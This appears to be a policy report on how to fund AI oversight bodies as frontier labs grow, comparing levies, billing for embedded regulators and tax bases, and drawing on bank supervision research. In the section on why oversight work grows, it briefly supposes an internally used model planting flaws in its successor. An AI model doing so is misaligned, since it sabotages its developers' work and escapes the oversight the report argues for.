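# Funding AI oversight as AI labs grow: taxing the labs and billing them for embedded regulators

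## What AI oversight costs today and how fast the labs are growing

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Oversight bodies, which include government offices and private groups, check the safety of those labs on the public's behalf. Their work ranges from testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon to reading a lab's internal safety documents. The government offices get most of their money from appropriations, which are funds that a legislature grants, usually one year at a time. The labs get their money from sales and investors, and both sources have grown far faster than public budgets.

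By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", which the writer Benjamin Todd published that October. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds the past year's actual revenue.) The UK's AI Security Institute, which a Bloomberg columnist in Mint ranked as the world's best-funded agency for testing AI models, has about £66 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the two labs' revenue. The equivalent US office has about $10 million.

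### What the public bodies have to spend

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, with more than 100 technical staff. Its main funding comes from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead. The institute's share was £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report. The £2 billion covers the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly over those four years, £240 million is £60 million a year. That is close enough to the reported £66 million to suggest that ministers in mid-2025 planned a roughly flat budget until spring 2030.

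They changed their minds within eighteen months. The autumn 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, which the Treasury tied to developing standards against AI's risks, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a breakdown of the Budget by the industry association techUK, lists the sum as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security. Neither account gives the period the money covers. Spread over the three financial years left in the settlement, it would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year, whereas spending it all in one year would triple the budget for that year only.

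The US office began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides that two NIST officials presented in June, gave the current level as $11.0 million and the request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, as $28.0 million. The White House requested that increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which fund the center, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House's draft went slightly lower.

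Hardly anyone in Washington argued against increasing the center's funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI also lobbied for more money. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits Congress to vote money later, and in November ABC News still reported the center's funding as $10 million. It also found that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

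Part of the trouble is how long federal budgeting takes. President Trump signed the act that funds the Commerce Department for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). NIST starts planning much earlier. Gates and Szakal's June 2026 slides show that it was already preparing its fiscal 2028 request, more than fifteen months before it could spend the money.

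For the EU AI Office, headcount is a better measure than spending, because its money is spread across several lines of the EU budget. Since 2 August 2026 the Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units, but several of those units promote AI instead of policing it. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan counted 36 people in the unit with the new powers. *EU blir världens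 AI-polis*, an August report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, gives an outside researcher's estimate of about 35 and says the job would probably take more than 150.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies just before the new powers took effect. These are probably the 38 additional posts in the financial statement attached to the European Union's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, rather than a doubling of the frontier team. In that statement, the Commission estimated that a set of new tasks would need 53 people, 15 moved from other work in the Office and 38 additional. The tasks were mainly supervising products that a company builds on its own model and AI inside the largest online platforms. The Commission estimated the cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in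 2027, with no posts financed from fees.

The same statement budgets about €4.9 million a year for 48 contract and seconded staff, or roughly €101,000 each, and about €188,000 for each permanent official. At those rates, staffing a frontier team of 40 would cost between €4 million and €8 million a year. The low pay also makes the posts hard to fill, as do slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

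The Office also never had a budget of its own. Euronews (2024) reported that before the Office's launch, the Commission told member states that the EU's 2021–2027 financial plan had no additional money for it, although it would need about 100 staff. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission planned to take most of the 2027 money for the new enforcers from the EU's programme for developing and spreading AI.

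### How fast the labs have grown

In mid-2025, while British ministers were settling the institute's four-year budget, Reuters reported annualised revenue of about $10 billion at OpenAI and $3 billion at Anthropic. About thirteen months later, their combined annualised revenue was $100 billion. Todd noted that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. A finance ministry that fixes an oversight budget four years ahead is also forecasting the labs' growth, usually without saying so.

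Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The $81 billion is about a thousand times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget.

Much of that money buys computing power, which has grown more slowly than revenue. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Spending on chips grows more slowly than that, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

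| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined annualised revenue | $13 billion, mid-2025 | $100 billion, July 2026 | nearly 8 times in about 13 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, worldwide | 2024 | mid-2026 | about 2.5 times a year |
| UK AI Security Institute, yearly budget | £60 million | about £100 million, if the new money covers three years | 1.7 times, then flat to 2030 |
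| US center, yearly budget | $11 million, fiscal 2026 | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | 2.5 times, if Congress votes it |
| EU AI Office, staff | about 100 planned, early 2024 | about 145, August 2026 | about 16% a year |

The two budget rows show that appropriations can rise sharply. If Congress approves the full request, the US center's budget will keep pace with chip sales for one year. But each further increase needs a new decision, and the labs' revenue grew nearly eightfold in less time than NIST takes to get from drafting a request to the start of the year it covers. Without a new decision, a budget can stay flat for many years. The UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission, one of the regulators the government expects to deal with AI, has had £17.1 million a year since 2012. Its chair said this amounted to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest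 hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

The two companies' revenue can't keep growing as it did in 2025–26, because two more such years would bring it to about $6 trillion, around a fifth of the US economy. An eightfold rise in sales also doesn't by itself mean eight times as much to check, since oversight work may grow more slowly than a company does.

### Who pays now

Taxpayers fund all three public bodies through a national treasury or the EU budget. As a lab grows, the treasury eventually collects more corporation tax from it and more income tax from its employees, but nothing ties that revenue to the oversight budget.

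Charities pay for much of the private oversight work. METR, a California research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, is a non-profit funded by donations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended it as an evaluator, though the Bloomberg columnist in Mint thought questions remained about its independence. Donors can give without waiting for a legislature to act, but the funding depends on a small number of them staying interested.

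The labs contribute mostly in kind, by giving outsiders access to models and staff time. The AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, and the labs give it access voluntarily. Even a contribution with a stated monetary value may not be cash. LBC described the UK's planned AI biosecurity lab as having up to £200 million of backing from OpenAI and Anthropic, but techUK specified that this meant model credits and access. The biosecurity lab can use credits to run models but not to pay salaries, and credits cost the companies less than their list price. Labs can also hire private auditors directly, and under the White House Accord of autumn 2026 they agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

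### Taxing the labs, or billing them for embedded regulators

One way to make oversight funding grow with the labs is to tax them. The government chooses a base, the quantity it will tax, such as revenue, profit or spending on computing, and sets a rate. As the base grows, the tax raises more money without anyone having to win a budget argument each year. Money from a general tax goes into the treasury, and the law doesn't reserve it for any particular use. A levy is a charge at a fixed rate on some measure of a company's size, and the law reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose, in this case AI oversight.

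The other way to fund oversight is to put regulators inside the labs and bill the labs for them. An embedded regulator is an official who works continuously inside one company, or on assignment to it, with legal powers to see documents and question staff. This is a form of supervision, which means continuing oversight by officials who have wide rights to information and discretion in using them. Supervision is much more extensive than testing a model once before its release. By contrast, the independent evaluators Amodei has suggested placing in the labs would be private experts without official powers, who stay only as long as their agreement with the lab allows. Regulators usually bill for officials through a cost-recovery assessment, in which they set their budget and then split it among the companies they oversee.

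An example with invented figures shows how these charges differ. Suppose three labs have yearly revenue of $60 billion, $40 billion and $5 billion. Their oversight body employs 60 people at $1 million each, which is much nearer to lab pay than to the Commission's €101,000, and spends another $45 million on computing and other costs, so it needs $105 million a year. A levy of 0.1% of revenue raises that amount, with the labs paying $60 million, $40 million and $5 million. A cost-recovery assessment in proportion to revenue produces the same three bills. If every lab's revenue doubles, the levy raises $210 million whether or not the body needs it, while the assessment still raises $105 million until the regulator sets a larger budget. A general tax of 0.1% would also raise $210 million, but the oversight body's funding would still depend on an appropriation.

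A government can tax the labs, embed regulators in them, or do both, although people sometimes present these as rival options. The tax is a source of money, while embedding determines where the staff work. A government could station officials in every lab and pay them out of ordinary appropriations, or it could spend a levy on a testing team that never enters a lab. It could also use the levy to pay for embedded staff. Embedding looks like a funding scheme here because the labs are billed for it, but billing works just as well for officials who stay in their own offices.

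Where officials work and who pays for them both affect the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. An official who spends years inside one lab may start to see problems the way its staff do, even if taxpayers cover the whole cost. An agency whose budget comes from three companies has reason to worry about losing one of them, even if none of its officials work inside a lab. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision, would also bring rule-making closer to the companies.

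## How much oversight a growing lab needs

Oversight work probably grows more slowly than a lab's revenue, and how much more slowly makes a large difference to the budget. Suppose that checking three labs costs $105 million a year today and that their revenue then grows eightfold. The annual bill would reach $840 million if the work grew in step with revenue, but about $297 million if it grew with the square root of revenue. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI labs. Most of the evidence comes from economists' studies of banks, which government supervisors have watched closely for decades.

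### Why the work grows

A larger lab gives overseers more to examine. It releases more models and updates them more often, and an updated model may behave differently from the one that testers saw. It also uses more of its models internally, sometimes before releasing them to the public. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company could do harm before any outsider has tested it, for instance by planting flaws in its successor. An official who looks only at launches would miss this, so oversight has to continue between launches. As the lab hires, officials also have more teams to meet and more safety documents to read.

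Other parts of oversight hardly grow with the lab. A lab needs only one procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, however many models go through it, and an official who already understands the procedure can check the next decision faster. This is the main reason to expect the work of oversight to grow less than the lab does.

Testing also takes computing power. An evaluator testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack has to run the whole task many times with different instructions, because one failure may only mean that the instructions were poor. Larger models usually cost more to run, and more capable ones can work for longer before they get stuck, so each attempt uses more computing power. Better chips offset part of the increase. An oversight body that can't afford enough attempts tends to underestimate what a model can do.

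Rising pay can push up an oversight body's budget even if its workload stays the same. Someone who can evaluate a frontier model can usually get a job at a lab, so the more the labs pay, the more an oversight body has to offer, or the more it asks its staff to give up. The $1 million a year per person in the worked example is Mark Thomas's figure for an engineer. Bank regulators have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) cites earlier research in which the net flow of staff from banking authorities to private firms rose in good times and fell in bad ones. That pattern would leave regulators short of people at the end of a boom. An AI boom likewise gives the labs more money to hire with while giving the regulator more to check.

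### A formula for the budget

Two short equations put these causes together:

budget = staff × cost per person + other costs

staff = k × size^e

Size can be any measure of the lab, and this example uses yearly revenue in billions of dollars. The constant k sets the general level of staffing. The exponent e is the elasticity, the percentage by which staff rise when size rises by 1%. A lab that doubles in size needs twice the staff if the elasticity is 1, but 41% more if it is 0.5, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

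The three invented labs have revenue of $60 billion, $40 billion and $5 billion, and the oversight body has 60 staff to divide among them. With an elasticity of 0.5, each lab's team is proportional to the square root of its revenue. The square roots are 7.75, 6.32 and 2.24, which add up to 16.3, so k must be about 3.7 for the teams to total 60. The labs then get teams of 29, 23 and 8.

If computing and other costs are split the same way, overseeing the three labs costs about $50 million, $41 million and $14 million. The smallest lab has less than 5% of the revenue but accounts for almost 14% of the work. If the labs were charged in proportion to revenue, it would pay $5 million, about a third of the cost of overseeing it.

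Now suppose that every lab's revenue doubles. Staff rise by 41%, from 60 to about 85. If other costs also rise by 41%, from $45 million to $64 million, the budget goes from $105 million to about $149 million. If pay has also risen by half, to $1.5 million a person, the budget is about $191 million. The pay rise adds $42 million, nearly as much as the $44 million that the extra work adds. The budget therefore has to rise by 82% when revenue doubles, even though the work grows by only 41%.

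The elasticity makes little difference until there have been several doublings, when its effect becomes large. In the table, pay stays at $1 million and other costs rise in proportion to staff.

| Elasticity | Staff if revenue doubles | Budget if revenue doubles | Staff if revenue rises eightfold | Budget if revenue rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | $105 million | 60 | $105 million |
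| 0.5 | 85 | $149 million | 170 | $297 million |
| 0.6 | 91 | $159 million | 209 | $366 million |
| 0.8 | 104 | $183 million | 317 | $554 million |
| 1 | 120 | $210 million | 480 | $840 million |

A finance ministry setting next year's budget could pick any elasticity between 0.5 and 0.8 and be off by at most about $34 million if revenue doubles. A ministry fixing four years of spending, as Britain's did in 2025, could be off by hundreds of millions. That is a reason to re-estimate the elasticity every year or two instead of writing it into law.

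The formula projects future budgets from a starting budget, but it can't show whether that budget is right. If 60 people are too few for today's labs, 85 will be too few for labs twice the size.

### How supervisors' hours rise with the size of a bank

Bank supervision is a useful comparison because it depends on judgement. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend distinguish it from regulation by the information each uses (*The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2016). Regulators apply rules to hard numbers, such as a bank's capital. Supervisors can also consider softer information, such as whether managers leave risk staff out of important decisions. An official reading a lab's safety case (its argument that a model is safe to release) would use similar judgement.

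The three economists had data on the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors logged each week at about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1998 and 2014. All of the companies had at least $1 billion in assets. On average, each received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, a little less than one full-time supervisor works.

Their first estimate of the elasticity was 0.62, according to New York Fed slides on the work. The blog post describes this as 62% more hours for a bank twice the size, but an elasticity of 0.62 implies about 54% more. In the 2021 paper, the elasticity is just under 1, so hours rise almost in proportion to assets. It falls to about 0.8 once the economists allow for a separate jump in attention at $10 billion in assets.

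Neither number should go straight into the formula, because logged hours reflect both how much work a bank takes to supervise and how much supervisors worry about it. A large bank takes fewer hours per dollar of assets to supervise, much as it needs fewer employees per dollar. But supervisors choose to spend extra time on large banks, because the failure of one would damage the rest of the economy. The economists wanted to separate these two effects.

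The economists asked how many hours of supervision a larger bank needs to have the same chance of getting into trouble the following year as a smaller one. Supervisors spend more hours on banks that already look shaky, so a simple comparison makes supervision look nearly useless. To get around this, they looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with the bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more, and small, sound banks get a full examination only every other year.

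The elasticity of cost with respect to bank size was 0.52 when trouble meant failure or a very poor supervisory rating, 0.60 when it meant failure alone, and 0.76 when it meant low profits. Only the first two are statistically distinguishable from 1. A bank twice as large therefore needs roughly 43% to 69% more supervisory hours to be equally safe. Supervisors gave larger banks more hours than that because they placed more weight on trouble at those banks.

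The elasticity of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore close to the lowest that the bank evidence supports, and it only keeps a larger lab as safe as a smaller one. A government that thinks an accident at a $120 billion lab would do more harm than one at a $60 billion lab should want the larger lab to be safer, and should budget for an elasticity nearer to 1.

Doubling a bank's supervision hours also lowered its chance of severe trouble in the next year by 2.3 percentage points on average, from a base of 5.3%. At banks with poor ratings, the reduction was about 8 points. The economists roughly estimated that, across the whole system, a 1% larger supervision budget would cost the Federal Reserve $16 million a year and prevent about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. They warn that other agencies would also have to spend more, which would bring the cost to $47 million.

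The timing of funding mattered too. After the 2007–09 financial crisis the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half, but staffing did not catch up with the number, size and riskiness of the banks it supervised until 2014. In the meantime, supervisors increased their hours at the largest banks by about 90% and cut their hours at banks below $10 billion by more than 20%. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its aftermath. An oversight body that waits for an AI accident before it hires would probably face the same delay.

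### What lenders did when their supervisors left

A stronger test of whether supervision matters would be to take it away from some companies and leave the law unchanged. Something close to that happened in the United States in 1983. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used it to study savings and loan associations, or thrifts, lenders that had specialised in home mortgages.

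The office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months. The official reason was better air connections, and Texas politicians had wanted the move since the 1950s, so it was unrelated to how the local thrifts were doing. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field. They split responsibility for almost 500 thrifts, though by later standards one supervisor should have had no more than three. Replacing the people who resigned took about two years, partly because the federal government ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983.

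Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in those five states with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. Both groups operated under the same federal rules, and their risky lending had followed parallel trends in the year before the move. Afterwards, thrifts in the five states raised the share of their assets in riskier property investments by roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and by more than 7 points at the peak. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Accounting devices made their reported capital look slightly better than before, but their core capital had fallen by about 1% of assets.

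The increase in risk-taking stopped when examiners returned. At the start of 1986, the other regional offices lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection of the region. This led to a rush of enforcement actions, and over 500 criminal referrals followed. The two economists estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 extra failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call the calculation behind that number naive.

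Texas had an oil and property boom in the early 1980s, which might explain the risky lending even without a change in supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche tested for this in several ways. They found the same pattern when they compared only Arkansas and Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. They did not find it among similar commercial banks in the same region, which could make the same kinds of loans but had a different supervisor.

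### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its examiners

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, is the closest parallel in banking to a fast-growing AI lab. Its assets quadrupled in about four years, from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It failed in March 2023 after customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

A Federal Reserve review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, found that US banking industry assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. The mismatch was larger at Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, while its assets grew from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, an internal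 watchdog. In those years the bank had about three dedicated examiners, with extra staff for particular examinations.

A $100 billion asset threshold made things worse. Banks below it got lighter supervision, and those above it got a dedicated team and stricter standards. The local supervisors asked for 12 more people, which would make a team of 20, only in March 2021, after Silicon Valley Bank had crossed the threshold early that year. Officials in Washington approved the request in June, but by December 2022 the team still had only 15 full-time members. Staff told the reviewers that they hadn't stepped up supervision earlier partly because senior officials didn't want them to apply the stricter standards before the bank reached $100 billion.

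By 2022 supervisors were spending 24,719 hours a year on the bank, about three times the 2019 figure, and its assets had also roughly tripled. But the hours grew only after the bank crossed the threshold, and the new team spent its first year learning about a bank that was already in trouble. The bank kept its satisfactory ratings until August 2022, seven months before it failed.

For AI, this is a reason to use a staffing formula that rises smoothly and to hire for the size a lab is expected to reach in a year or two. If the supervisors had followed the 0.5 rule from 2018, their team would have been 41% larger by the time the bank reached $100 billion.

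More money for supervision alone might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve OIG mainly blamed the bank's own management, which had bought long-term bonds and removed its protection against rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve also blamed a policy shift after 2018 that made supervisors wait for more evidence before acting, and a pause in examinations during the pandemic. It said the effect of the staffing squeeze was difficult to quantify. But the agency that insures US deposits said staff shortages had slowed its response to problems at Signature Bank, which failed the same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). Michael Barr, who led the Silicon Valley Bank review, suggested that the Federal Reserve should look at how the intensity of supervision can keep pace with a firm's growth, according to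 the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Bank Failure Reports Point to Increased Scrutiny of US Banks*.

### How far the bank evidence applies to AI

The direction of these results probably carries over to AI better than the numbers do. Thrifts took more risk when unsupervised because their owners kept the profits while the insurance fund covered much of the loss. Labs have no deposit insurance, but they too would keep most of the gain from releasing a model early and bear only part of the losses from a serious accident.

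The elasticity of 0.5 to 0.8 is a much weaker guide. Eisenbach and colleagues needed data on hundreds of banks, including which ones got into trouble. There are only a handful of frontier labs and no agreed measure of a lab in trouble, so nobody could repeat their study for AI today. Bank supervisors also had well-tested methods, while researchers are still working out what to look for in a lab. An extra hour examining a lab may therefore achieve less than an extra hour examining a bank, or it may achieve more because so few people are examining labs.

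Comparing a large bank with a small one is also different from following one company as it grows. A bank that has been large for thirty years has had time to build up its controls, and its supervisors have had time to learn them, but a lab that has grown eightfold in a year and its supervisors have not had that time. Silicon Valley Bank's risk management fell behind its growth, which suggests that fast growth requires more oversight than size alone does, and that 0.5 is too low for a lab growing this quickly.

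### Objections to letting the budget grow

One objection is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small lab could train a model better at designing viruses than any of its larger rivals' models, and a large lab could earn billions from harmless chatbots. Computing power has a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring labs to get a regulator's approval before deploying their most powerful models, acknowledges that a computing threshold may fail to filter out safe models.

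This is a good reason not to let revenue decide how staff divide their time. Bank supervisors don't, and they spend close to four times as many hours on a bank with a middling rating of 3 as on an equally large bank with the best rating. Size can set the total budget while the overseers send people wherever the risk is highest. A minimum team for every lab would also help. If each of the three invented labs gets 10 people regardless of size, and the remaining 30 follow the square-root rule, the teams become 24, 22 and 14, and the smallest lab has almost twice as many overseers as before. But the fixed part doesn't grow with revenue. When revenue doubles, total staff rises from 60 to only 72 instead of 85, so the minimum would need to rise as models become more capable.

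A second objection is that there are only a few labs to oversee. *Certified Safe* counts the small pool of models as an advantage for regulators, since reaching dangerous capabilities takes large investments. Having few labs does reduce the number of overseers needed. Under the formula, a single lab with all $105 billion of revenue would need about 38, whereas three labs sharing that revenue need 60. But the bill still grows, because each lab is getting bigger. Having few labs also leaves fewer people to call on in an emergency. In 1986 the thrift regulators could borrow 250 staff from eleven other regions. AI has no such reserve of trained examiners, so an oversight body has to hire them before it needs them.

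The strongest of the four objections may be that AI tools could make checking cheaper. Models can already read documents and write test code, so an oversight body that uses them well might do the same work with far fewer people, which would lower k in the formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, k has to fall by about 29% every time revenue doubles for the staff to stay at 60. Tools might achieve that for a while. But the cost of computing would offset part of the saving on staff, and the labs can use the same tools to produce more models and paperwork to check. An overseer also has to be careful about using a lab's own model to judge that lab.

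Automated tools can also direct staff to the wrong work. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to recommend how many hours examiners should spend on each bank and topic. For Silicon Valley Bank, it recommended 50 hours on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, in both 2019 and 2020. Officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model had been designed for much smaller banks. The examiners spent more hours in total than it recommended, but one person at the local Reserve Bank still called the recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". Cutting an oversight budget would be reasonable once tools have been shown to save work, but risky before then.

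Finally, more funding can't give an oversight body access that the law doesn't provide. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that the labs warrant supervision because no other form of regulation would be adequate. But supervision takes legal powers as well as staff. Without those powers, an oversight body could double its staff and still see only what the labs choose to show it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary access, is in roughly this position. More money would let it run more tests on the models it receives, but each extra person would add less than in a body that could demand documents.

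Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. Supervision of the thrifts failed when supervisors left, even though the law stayed the same. Hiring takes longer than most legislatures expect, so it makes sense to fund some of the staff before the powers take effect and leave the larger increases until officials can use them. Officials also have to be willing to act. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers and three times as many hours as in 2019, but they still rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory when it failed.

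## Taxing the labs: what to tax and at what rate

A tax that pays only for oversight can be very small. For the three invented labs, 0.1% of revenue covers the $105 million annual cost of overseeing them. Most of the AI taxes now under discussion would raise at least ten times as much, because their sponsors want to fund jobs, welfare or the arts. A legislature could use the same base as one of these taxes and set a much lower rate.

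*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that a tax's purpose affects what it should fall on. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall on the harmful activity, at a rate close to the damage done. A tax meant to fund oversight can fall on anything that grows with the overseers' work, and its rate only has to be high enough to pay for that work.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest tax base to measure, because companies already report it and auditors already check it. Labs that lose money would still pay a tax on revenue. Revenue rises with the number of customers and products, and so with much of the overseers' work, but it doesn't reflect models that a lab uses only internally.

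The difficult part is deciding which revenue to tax. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, but Google also builds its Gemini models into search and office software. A levy on all of Google's revenue would tax its advertising, while a levy on separate Gemini sales would miss much of the models' use. Faivre and Cen suggest counting whatever a company markets as AI, which would also discourage exaggerated claims about AI. Another solution is to tax Google's internal use of Gemini as if it were sold at the price outsiders pay.

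A House bill introduced in August 2026 by Greg Casar and two other Democrats partly does this, because it counts some transactions between affiliated companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Three per cent of the three labs' revenue is $3.15 billion, 30 times what their overseers need.

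A lab could shrink its taxable revenue by selling through a cloud company and recording only its share of the price, or by booking sales through a foreign subsidiary. A levy on sales to customers in the taxing country, wherever the seller is based, would still cover sales booked through the subsidiary. Arthur Mensch, head of the French lab Mistral, proposed such a levy in the Financial Times, at 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue. It would apply to every commercial provider operating in Europe and pay into a fund for new content and the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. In return, developers would get legal certainty about training on material they find online. If the three labs made all their sales in Europe, they would pay $1.05 billion to $1.58 billion.

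Customers would probably pay most of a revenue levy through higher prices if competing labs owed it too. A 0.1% levy would add two cents to a $20 subscription.

### Profit

A profit tax falls on the companies that can most easily afford it, but profit is a poor measure of how much oversight a lab needs. Suppose the largest of the three labs makes $6 billion and the other two lose money. The largest would pay the whole $105 million, a rate of 1.75%, and if it made no profit one year, the overseers would get nothing. A lab losing money because it was racing to train a more powerful model would pay no tax.

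Tax rules make this more likely. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of some equipment in the year they buy it, and data centers qualify (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). A lab that keeps building could therefore report little taxable profit for years. Profit is also easy to move. Multinationals transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries (Irwin, Wu and Barez 2026, *Position*), and a trained model is an intangible asset. Google's profit comes largely from advertising, so its AI profit would have to be separated from the rest, as with its revenue.

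Economists look more favorably on taxing unusually high profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that a government can tax returns above what a company needed to justify investing without discouraging the investment, and that shareholders would bear the cost. These returns are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that paid off. An excess-profit tax could raise a lot of money, but its revenue would be too irregular to pay a regulator's salaries.

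### Computing spend

Computing spend probably tracks the need for oversight better than revenue does, because it includes training and internal use. Suppose the three labs spend $30 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion on computing. A charge of 0.175% would raise $105 million, with bills of $52.5 million, $43.75 million and $8.75 million. The smallest lab would pay $3.75 million more than under a revenue levy, bringing its bill closer to the $14 million that the square-root formula gives as the cost of overseeing it. This result depends on the invented spending figures, but young labs often do spend heavily before they have much revenue.

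Most labs' spending is easy to check from their cloud bills. Google has no such bill because it runs its models in its own data centers, and other labs could avoid the charge by building their own. Faivre and Cen suggest also charging for internal use, by a unit such as an hour of server time.

Electricity is a simpler unit to tax because utilities already meter it. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers above one megawatt a cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that it would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and public lands. A rate of about 0.06 cents would raise $105 million, though data centers unrelated to AI would pay some of it.

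The main proposal designed to fund oversight is a charge on computing. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that Congress create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on the body that polices US stockbrokers. It would set its own budget, subject to a government supervisor's approval, and collect the charge from computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The charge would also cover foreign and open-weight models (those whose developers publish them for anyone to run) whenever they ran on American infrastructure. With so many payers, no single lab could use its contribution as leverage over the organisation.

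Thomas proposes that the law set upper and lower limits on the charge, as percentages of computing spending, to prevent both underfunding and unchecked growth. He gives no figures. If the limits were 0.1% and 0.25%, the three labs' spending of $60 billion would allow a budget between $60 million and $150 million, and $105 million is well within that range. But if oversight work grows with the square root of spending, the lower limit would exceed what the overseers need once spending has roughly tripled. After an eightfold rise, they would have to collect $480 million when they needed $297 million. A lower limit in dollars, adjusted for changes in pay, would protect the budget without this problem.

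Korinek and Lockwood object to computing taxes in general because chips and data centers are capital used to produce other things, so taxing them discourages investment. They would rather tax AI services that people consume. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that governments should help workers adapt instead of slowing AI's development. Both arguments concern taxes meant to deal with AI's economic effects. A 0.175% charge would add $1.75 million to a $1 billion computing order, too little to change many investment decisions.

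### Tokens sold

Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Labs commonly price access per million tokens. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on commercial AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, and proposed using the money to reduce the federal debt or help workers who lose out to AI. Those figures imply at least 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. At that volume, a tax of about half a cent per million tokens could raise $105 million for an oversight body.

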